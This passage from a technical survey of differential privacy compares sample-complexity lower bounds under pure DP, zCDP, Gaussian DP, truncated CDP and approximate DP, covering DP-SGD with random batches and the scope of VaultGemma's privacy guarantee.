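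O( (d·log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β)) / (αε) ).

For fixed α, β, ε and δ, this is O(d log d).

Their learner extends the exponential mechanism to lists of candidates that depend on the data. In a simple example, a point has label 1 if it lies in an unknown linear subspace of dimension at most d, and the candidates are the subspaces that the positive examples span. Deleting one example can remove a candidate V from the list, but the remaining examples in V still span a subspace W that has one dimension less and contains at most one example fewer. The mechanism adds 1 + (2/ε)·log(8/δ) to a candidate's score for each dimension below d. This makes V at most δ/8 times as likely as W, so the candidates that could be removed have a total probability below δ. Like the histogram algorithm, this learner can produce outputs that are impossible on a neighbouring dataset, so it fails zCDP for every ρ.

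Thresholds need far fewer examples than their Littlestone dimension suggests, and several researchers conjectured that the sample complexity of every class is at most polynomial in its VC dimension and in log* of its Littlestone dimension. Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (November 2026). For every L ≥ 4, they construct a class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L for which every (1, n^(−1.1))-DP learner, proper or improper, needs Ω(L log L) examples. This matches the upper bound of Moran and Yan up to a constant factor.

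The proof hides a sequence of m = L − 2 nested sets, and shows that an accurate learner can be turned into a private procedure for naming an element of the largest one. Each record is blank with probability 1/2 and otherwise reveals one randomly chosen set in the sequence. Suppose we blank out the N_j records that reveal set j, and then tell the procedure all the other sets. There remain r = (m + 1)⁴ equally likely candidates for the missing set, and each adds different new elements. The chance of naming an element that first appears in set j is then at most 1/r. By group privacy, restoring the N_j records raises this chance to at most

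e^(N_j)/r + δ·(e^(N_j) − 1)/(e − 1).

Every element first appears in one of the m sets, so these chances must add up to the procedure's probability of success, which is at least 4/5. This requires a typical N_j to be of order log m. Since N_j averages n/(2m), n must be of order m log m. The groups are only of logarithmic size, as in the lower bound for continual counting.

### Pure DP, zCDP and representation dimension

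The sample complexity of pure DP learning depends on the representation dimension, which Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer introduced in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (2014). Suppose we draw a list of functions at random without seeing any data, as in the improper learner for point functions. The representation dimension R is the logarithm of the shortest list length for which, whatever the target and the distribution of points, the list contains a function with error at most 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. For fixed α, β and ε, the sample complexity is Θ(R), so a pure DP learner exists exactly when R is finite.

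A short list yields a learner through the exponential mechanism, and a learner also yields a short list. Suppose an ε-DP learner has error at most 1/4 with probability 3/4 on n examples. Replacing all n examples with copies of one fixed example lowers the probability of an accurate output by a factor of at most e^(nε). A list of about 2e^(nε) independent outputs on the copied example therefore contains an accurate function with probability at least 3/4, which gives R ≤ nε + 0.7.

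No published paper appears to characterise the classes that zCDP learners can learn, but the same argument settles it. Under ρ-zCDP, the KL divergence between the outputs on a real sample and on the fixed dataset is at most ρn². An event with probability 3/4 on the real sample then has probability at least exp(−(4/3)(ρn² + log 2)) on the fixed one. Repeating the learner often enough on the fixed dataset gives

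R ≤ (4/3)·ρn² + 1.3.

So a zCDP learner exists only if R is finite, in which case a pure DP learner exists too. Conversely, every pure DP learner satisfies zCDP, so the two definitions allow learners for exactly the same classes.

A result in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) leads to the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. The paper shows that a class is learnable under pure DP if some learner, given a fixed number k of examples, does slightly better than guessing and its output has bounded average KL divergence from one fixed distribution. Under ρ-zCDP, that distribution can be the learner's output distribution on k copies of a fixed example, and the divergence is at most ρk².

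The inequality also limits how much data zCDP can save. If a zCDP learner needs n examples, a pure DP learner needs at most order ρn² of them, for fixed α, β and ε. Bun and Steinke proved a theorem of this kind for averages. Suppose a ρ-zCDP mechanism with ρ ≤ α² estimates a list of averages from n records, with an expected error of at most α on every dataset. The error can be that of the worst average, or any other norm in which each record has length at most 1. Then some ε-DP mechanism achieves an error of 10α with

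n′ = (4/(εα))·(ρn² + 1)

records, rounded up. With ε, α and ρ fixed, n′ is of order n².

The proof starts with a maximal set of possible answers in which every two are at least a few multiples of α apart. Because an accurate zCDP mechanism exists, the packing lemma implies that the logarithm of the set's size is at most of order ρn² + 1. No further answer can be added to the set, so every possible answer is close to one already in it. The exponential mechanism, which is purely private, can then pick an answer from the set that is close to the correct one, with an error proportional to the logarithm of the set's size divided by εn′. It does not run the zCDP mechanism, which the proof uses only to bound the size of the set.

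The square is necessary, because d averages need order √d records under zCDP and order d under pure DP, while histograms need order √(log T) and log T. However, the theorem is loose in α, since for d averages it gives a pure DP mechanism that needs order d/(α³ε) records, whereas Laplace noise needs only order d/(αε).

Approximate DP allows no such conversion, and it can make learning possible where zCDP cannot, as a class of lines shows. Take a grid of p by p points, with p prime and arithmetic modulo p, and let each function label the points of one line y = ax + b with 1 and the rest with 0. Any two different points on a line determine it. As Stemmer and Tsfadia note for lines in the plane, an approximate-DP learner therefore needs only a constant number of examples. The learner can split the sample into groups, let each group with two different positive examples vote for the line through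 them, and apply a stability-based algorithm to the votes.

Under zCDP, the number of examples must grow with p. The proof uses a distribution that draws half of the examples uniformly from the target line and half uniformly from the whole grid. A function h with error at most 1/4 must label 1 a share of the line that exceeds its share of the grid by about one half. For a fixed h and a random line, any two points on the line are independent, so the share of the line that h labels 1 has variance at most 1/(4p) around its share of the grid. By Chebyshev's inequality, h is accurate for at most about one line in p. A list drawn without looking at the data therefore needs almost p functions, and R is at least about log p.

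The limit on p goes away if every prime has its own grid and the class consists of all the lines in all the grids. Two positive examples still identify the target, and the Littlestone dimension is 2. By Moran and Yan's theorem, this class has an approximate DP learner that uses a fixed number of examples. But its representation dimension is infinite, so it has no pure DP or zCDP learner for any value of ε or ρ.

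The table below gives the order of the sample complexities for fixed α, β, ε and ρ. For thresholds, it leaves out the dependence on δ and lower-order factors.

| Class on T points | No privacy | ε-DP | ρ-zCDP | (ε, δ)-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions, improper | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Point functions, proper | constant | log T | √(log T) | log(1/δ) |
| Thresholds | constant | log T | √(log T) | log* T |
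| Lines in one grid | constant | log T | √(log T) | log(1/δ) |
| All possible labellings | T | T | T | T |

The zCDP entry for lines comes from adding Gaussian noise to the votes for each line instead of using the stability-based algorithm. The entry for thresholds relies on Feldman and Xiao's bound that R is of order log T.

Bun and Steinke asked in 2016 for a simple characterisation of the number of records that concentrated DP requires. For learning functions, the representation dimension R only bounds this number between order √R and order R. Thresholds reach the lower end, and the class of all labellings of T points reaches the upper end because even a non-private learner needs T examples. Two classes can therefore have the same representation dimension but need very different numbers of examples under zCDP.

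## Definitions in between, and the bounds that apply to noisy gradient descent

Packing arguments need a privacy definition that gives some protection even to groups of n people, which zCDP does and approximate DP does not. Several definitions lie between the two or close to one of them, and whether the zCDP lower bounds hold under each depends mostly on what it guarantees for large groups.

### Gaussian differential privacy

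Suppose an attacker sees the output of a mechanism and has to guess whether the input was D or D′. A guess of D′ is a false alarm if the input was D and a detection if it was D′. Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, or μ-GDP, compares this attacker with someone who sees one number and has to guess whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with variance 1. The definition requires that the attacker never do better:

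Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate) ≤ μ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every way of guessing. Under 1-GDP, an attacker who accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent detects D′ at most 26 per cent of the time. Gaussian noise satisfies μ-GDP with μ = Δ/σ. At the noise level σ = 6.15Δ, which matches (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP, μ is 0.16 and the detection rate is at most 7 per cent.

μ-GDP implies (μ²/2)-zCDP, with no loss for Gaussian noise. Under μ-GDP, the mechanism's two output distributions are at least as hard to tell apart as N(0,1) and N(μ,1). By a theorem of David Blackwell, the same random processing then turns these two normal distributions into the mechanism's two output distributions. Processing never increases a Rényi divergence, and the divergence of order α between the normal distributions is μ²α/2, so the mechanism's divergence is at most μ²α/2, as (μ²/2)-zCDP requires.

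The converse fails, since zCDP with ρ = 1/2 does not imply 1-GDP. Randomised response that reports the true bit 74 per cent of the time satisfies zCDP with ρ = 1/2, as Gaussian noise with μ = 1 does. An attacker who believes the report has a false alarm rate of 26 per cent and a detection rate of 74 per cent, but 1-GDP allows a detection rate of at most 64 per cent at that false alarm rate.

In November 2026 Chen and colleagues found the smallest μ that ρ-zCDP guarantees. It is 2Φ⁻¹(e^t/(1 + e^t)), where t solves t·tanh(t/2) = ρ, and randomised response attains it. For ρ = 1/2 it is 1.28. In general it lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), which gives the chain

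μ-GDP ⇒ (μ²/2)-zCDP ⇒ 2μ-GDP.

The harder step is proved by contradiction. If a mechanism violates the GDP bound, some attacker has lower error rates than the bound allows. The attacker's guess is an output with two possible values, and its Rényi divergence at one well-chosen order exceeds the zCDP limit.

Every √(2ρ)-GDP mechanism therefore satisfies ρ-zCDP, and every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies √(8ρ)-GDP. For any estimation problem, the minimax risk under ρ-zCDP lies between the minimax risks under GDP at these two parameters. Every lower bound for (μ²/2)-zCDP, including the packing bounds, also holds for μ-GDP, so no μ-GDP mechanism can locate a Gaussian mean whose range is unbounded.

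GDP parameters compose as √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), and the parameter for a group of k people is kμ. Converting from zCDP to GDP before composing gives better totals than converting afterward, unlike converting to (ε, δ)-DP early. For 100 releases that each satisfy 0.005-zCDP, adding the zCDP parameters first gives ρ = 1/2 and so μ = 1.28, while converting each release first gives about 1.25.

### Approximate zCDP

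Bun and Steinke defined a version of zCDP with a failure probability. A mechanism satisfies δ-approximate ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, there is an event of probability at least 1 − δ for the run on each dataset, such that the outputs conditioned on these events satisfy the ρ-zCDP bound. The definition does not limit the output outside these events.

Every (ε, δ)-DP mechanism satisfies δ-approximate (ε²/2)-zCDP, because its output distributions agree with those of an ε-DP mechanism except with probability δ. The definition therefore allows stability-based histograms, so the packing bounds fail. Such a histogram also works with Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ and a threshold of 1 + √(2 log(1/δ)/ρ), and it then needs only on the order of √(log(1/δ)/ρ) records, even for an infinite list.

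### Truncated concentrated privacy

*Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP* (Bun, Dwork and colleagues, 2018) defines truncated CDP (tCDP), which keeps only some of the zCDP conditions. A mechanism satisfies (ρ, ω)-tCDP if the Rényi divergence between its outputs on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα for every order α between 1 and ω. This is the same as zCDP when ω is infinite. If ω is finite, the privacy loss has a Gaussian tail up to about 2ρω, beyond which the tail needs to fall only exponentially. No output can have infinite loss, so stability-based algorithms fail this definition too.

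A group of k people has the guarantee (k²ρ, ω/k) as long as k is below ω. The cutoff falls as the group grows, and Bun and colleagues describe the protection as strong only up to groups of order √ρ·ω. For larger groups, they bound the KL divergence between the two output distributions by

e^(k/(ω−1)) · ω²ρ.

With ρ = 0.01 and ω = 10, this is about 260 for a group of 50, where zCDP would give k²ρ = 25. The protection is weak but never disappears, so packing still gives a lower bound. Setting k = n limits the information that the output carries about the dataset to e^(n/(ω−1))·ω²ρ nats. If the dataset consists of n copies of one of T values, an accurate histogram then requires

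n ≥ (ω − 1) · log( log(T/4)/(2ω²ρ) ).

The bound grows with log log T, rather than √(log T) as under zCDP. With constants dropped and the same ρ and ω, increasing the string length from 64 to 65,536 bits raises the bound from 28 records to 90 and the zCDP requirement from about 67 to 2,100.

Bun and colleagues match the lower bound up to a constant with a new kind of noise. For each count, they draw a Gaussian number G and add ω·arsinh(G/ω). The inverse hyperbolic sine, arsinh(x), is close to x for small x and to log(2x) for large x. So typical noise is nearly Gaussian, but the largest of T draws is of order ω·log log T.

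Truncation reduces the number of records a learner needs but does not make new classes learnable. The argument that bounded the representation dimension under zCDP requires only a finite KL divergence between the outputs on any two datasets, which tCDP provides. A class with a tCDP learner therefore has a finite representation dimension and a pure DP learner.

### The √d bound needs only order 2

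The lower bound for d averages holds under all of these definitions because fingerprinting changes one record at a time. Steinke notes that his fingerprinting proof uses privacy in only one step, which compares a person's average score on the real dataset with their average score on the altered one. Any definition that supports this kind of comparison gives a similar bound.

For Rényi divergence, the comparison takes two lines. Let P be the output distribution on the real dataset and Q the distribution on the altered one, and let f be the person's score as a function of the output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

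E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = E_Q[f·(P/Q − 1)] ≤ √(E_Q[f²]) · √(e^(D₂) − 1),

where D₂ is the divergence of order 2. Under ρ-zCDP, D₂ is at most 2ρ. In the earlier setting of n people and d attributes with answers ±1, a mean squared error of 1/6 per attribute forces the scores to add up to at least d/6, while the typical size of a score on the altered dataset is at most √(d/6). Together these give

n ≥ 0.41 · √d / √(e^(2ρ) − 1),

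or about 0.29·√(d/ρ) for small ρ. The same bound holds for (ρ, ω)-tCDP whenever ω exceeds 2, since no other order appears in the proof. Approximate zCDP adds a term of order δd to each score, which is harmless if δ is a small fraction of 1/n.

The table gives the order of the number of records needed at a fixed error, for ρ up to 1. The histogram column assumes that T is large, and δ is again a small fraction of 1/n.

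| Definition | d averages | Histogram over T values | T infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-GDP | √d/μ | √(log T)/μ | impossible |
| ρ-zCDP | √(d/ρ) | √(log T/ρ) | impossible |
| (ρ, ω)-tCDP | √(d/ρ) | ω·log(log T/(ω²ρ)) | impossible |
| δ-approximate ρ-zCDP | √(d/ρ) | √(log(1/δ)/ρ) | possible |

### Noisy gradient descent on random batches

Most private training of neural networks uses a form of noisy gradient descent called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Neural networks have no useful bound L on the length of a gradient, so the algorithm enforces one. Each step has four parts:

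1. Draw a random batch that contains each record with probability s.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size, and move the parameters a short distance against the result.

Replacing one record moves the sum by at most 2C for any network. If every batch is the full dataset, each step satisfies zCDP with ρ = 2C²/σ², and T steps satisfy Tρ-zCDP.

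Full batches are expensive, and a small random batch should also help privacy, since most steps do not use a given person's record at all. Approximate DP gives credit for this. Let b be the probability of some outcome when the person is in the batch, and a the probability when the person is not. Under (ε, δ)-DP, b ≤ e^ε·a + δ, so the overall probability is

(1 − s)·a + s·b ≤ (1 + s(e^ε − 1))·a + sδ.

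Replacing a person's record with one that has no effect gives the same output probabilities as leaving that person out of the batch. If each person is in the batch with probability s, an (ε, δ)-DP guarantee therefore improves to (log(1 + s(e^ε − 1)), sδ)-DP. Steinke proves the same formula for any two neighbouring datasets. With s = 0.01, (1, 10⁻⁸)-DP becomes (0.017, 10⁻¹⁰)-DP. The improvement requires that the batch stay secret and that people enter it roughly independently. If a coin flip put either everyone or nobody in the batch, any output that reflected the data would reveal that everyone was in it.

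Under zCDP, the same random batches bring no improvement. Let P be the output distribution of a step when the person is in the batch and Q the distribution when the person is not, with D_α(P‖Q) = ρα as for Gaussian noise. The exponential moment for the mixture sP + (1 − s)Q against Q is at least the part that comes from P:

E_Q[((sP + (1−s)Q)/Q)^α] ≥ s^α · E_Q[(P/Q)^α] = s^α · e^((α−1)ρα).

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives a divergence of at least

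ρα − (α/(α−1)) · log(1/s).

The subtracted term stays close to log(1/s) however large α is, while ρα keeps growing, so no parameter smaller than ρ satisfies the zCDP condition at every order. The high moments depend almost entirely on the rare runs that include the person, and the noise protects that person no better in those runs than it would without sampling.

The improvement is large at low orders but shrinks as the order grows. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the divergence of order 2 corresponds to a parameter of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, close to s²ρ. At order 100, the parameter would have to be at least 0.053, and at order 1,000 at least 0.095.

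Truncated CDP (tCDP) bounds the Rényi divergence only at orders below a cutoff. Bun and colleagues prove that, for small ρ and s, running a ρ-zCDP step on a random fraction s of the data satisfies tCDP with parameter 13s²ρ and cutoff log(1/s)/(4ρ), and that both are optimal up to constants. In the example these are 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 11.5. The first parameter adds up across steps while the cutoff stays the same, so 1,000 steps satisfy (0.13, 11.5)-tCDP, which converts to ε ≈ 3.2 at δ = 10⁻⁸. Adding up the zCDP parameters instead gives ρ = 100 and ε ≈ 186 at the same δ.

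The gradient sum over a full batch would be 100 times as large, so it could carry 100 times as much noise for the same noise in the *average* gradient, and the parameter would be s²ρ per step. A random batch of one per cent therefore has roughly the privacy of a full batch and takes one per cent of the computation, but zCDP does not capture this privacy benefit.

The choice of definition also affects which lower bound is informative. The zCDP bound at ρ = 100 is valid for the 1,000 steps but nearly useless. The order-2 argument applies with ρ = 0.13, which makes √(d/ρ) 28 times as large. Random batches therefore save computation but don't remove the √d from DP-SGD's privacy term.

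### How many gradients a private learner needs

Privacy also affects running time. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, count how many single-record gradients a learner must compute to reach excess loss γ on a convex problem with LD = 1. The learner requests a batch and receives only a message, which can take any form, from a mechanism that satisfies ρ-zCDP with respect to the gradients in that batch. DP-SGD is the special case where the message is a noisy sum.

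Without privacy, order 1/γ² gradients are necessary and sufficient when d is at least of order 1/γ². With private messages, Menart and Nikolov prove that the learner needs at least order

√d/(γ²√ρ)

gradients, and at least order d/(γ²mρ) if no batch exceeds m. Both bounds assume that the learner asks for gradients at no more than about d/log(1/γ) different points. DP-SGD with suitable settings matches their sum, so the bounds are tight once d is above about 1/(γ⁴ρ), up to logarithms.

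The proof hides about 1/γ² random directions in the loss function. To achieve low loss, the learner's answer must align with all of them, which takes order d nats of information about each. Each gradient reveals only one direction. If c gradients in a batch reveal the same direction, replacing that direction with another changes c gradients, so group privacy limits the message to ρc² nats about that direction. Because only limited precision matters, a message never carries more than order d useful nats about one direction. The most efficient plan is therefore to collect about √(d/ρ) copies of the same gradient in one batch, once for each direction. Smaller batches are less efficient because the privacy limit grows with the square of c.

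(A further term in the loss penalises movement within a hidden subspace of dimension d/2. It stops the learner from adding large components in directions that the loss would otherwise ignore, which could hide how well its answer lines up.)

For d = 10⁶, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, ignoring constants, a learner without privacy needs about 100 gradients, and a learner that sends private messages needs about 100,000. DP-SGD with batches of at most 100 records needs about a million. Without privacy, by contrast, large batches tend to waste gradients.

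Menart and Nikolov require each message to satisfy zCDP but state the guarantee for the finished model as (ε, δ)-DP. They explain that they use both definitions because subsampling does not amplify zCDP and approximate DP has poor group privacy. The proof needs a useful guarantee for about √(d/ρ) gradients at once, or 1,000 in the example, but an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸ is vacuous for more than 18. They show that truncated CDP can replace zCDP in both the upper and the lower bound. They leave open whether messages that satisfy only approximate DP would allow a faster learner.

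For sufficiently smooth losses, every (ε, δ)-DP learner, however it works internally, needs at least order √d/(γ√log(1/δ)) + min(1/γ², n) gradients. The proof uses fingerprinting, which relies on the learner's answer not revealing which records it looked at. In the example above, with δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 2,400 gradients. The bound doesn't depend on ε, and a slightly modified version of an existing algorithm nearly matches it. A smaller ε raises the lowest error that a learner can reach, but not the number of gradients needed for a given error above that level.

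### Judging an algorithm by its building blocks

To find the lower bound that applies to a private algorithm, list every step that uses the data, find the strongest definition that all the steps satisfy, and apply that definition's lower bound at the algorithm's total privacy parameter. The common steps are:

| Step | Strongest definition | Packing bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, exponential mechanism, randomised response | ε-DP | log T |
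| Gaussian noise | μ-GDP, and so zCDP | √(log T) |
| Gaussian noise on a secret random batch | tCDP at the improved parameter | log log T |
| Stability-based release | (ε, δ)-DP | none beyond log(1/δ) |

An algorithm that combines Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and the exponential mechanism satisfies zCDP, but if one step is stability-based, the whole algorithm satisfies only approximate DP. For example, when estimating a Gaussian mean of unknown location, the type of histogram used to find the rough centre determines which lower bound applies.

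This procedure also applies to published systems. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2020 US Census used zCDP for its noisy measurements, so the packing bounds apply to them. Developers of language models usually state (ε, δ) guarantees because they train on random batches.

### What a guarantee for a language model covers

For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, from scratch with DP-SGD. Its technical report gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not each person or document, because Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together.

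The guarantee weakens quickly for text that spans several sequences. By the group privacy formula for (ε, δ)-DP, the additive term is 0.46 for 12 sequences and above 1 for 13. The stated pair therefore gives no guarantee for a person whose writing fills more than 12 sequences, or roughly 12,000 tokens. The training algorithm protects such a person somewhat better because its steps satisfy tCDP, but how much better can't be determined from a single (ε, δ) pair.

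Fingerprinting bounds are the relevant lower bounds for noisy gradient descent. Steinke's explicit version requires δ ≤ 1/(100n), which at VaultGemma's δ limits it to about 90 million sequences, or 93 billion tokens. Pretraining sets are often much larger. The order-2 argument has no such condition, so it is better suited to DP-SGD on very large datasets.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the rates for convex learning give only a rough sense of scale. With d = 10⁹ and VaultGemma's ε and δ, the privacy term in the convex formula equals the statistical term at d·log(1/δ)/ε² ≈ 6 billion sequences, or about 6 trillion tokens. A lower bound over all convex losses also holds over any larger class that contains them, but it limits only the worst case in the class, so a particular network could still lose less accuracy when learning from ordinary text.
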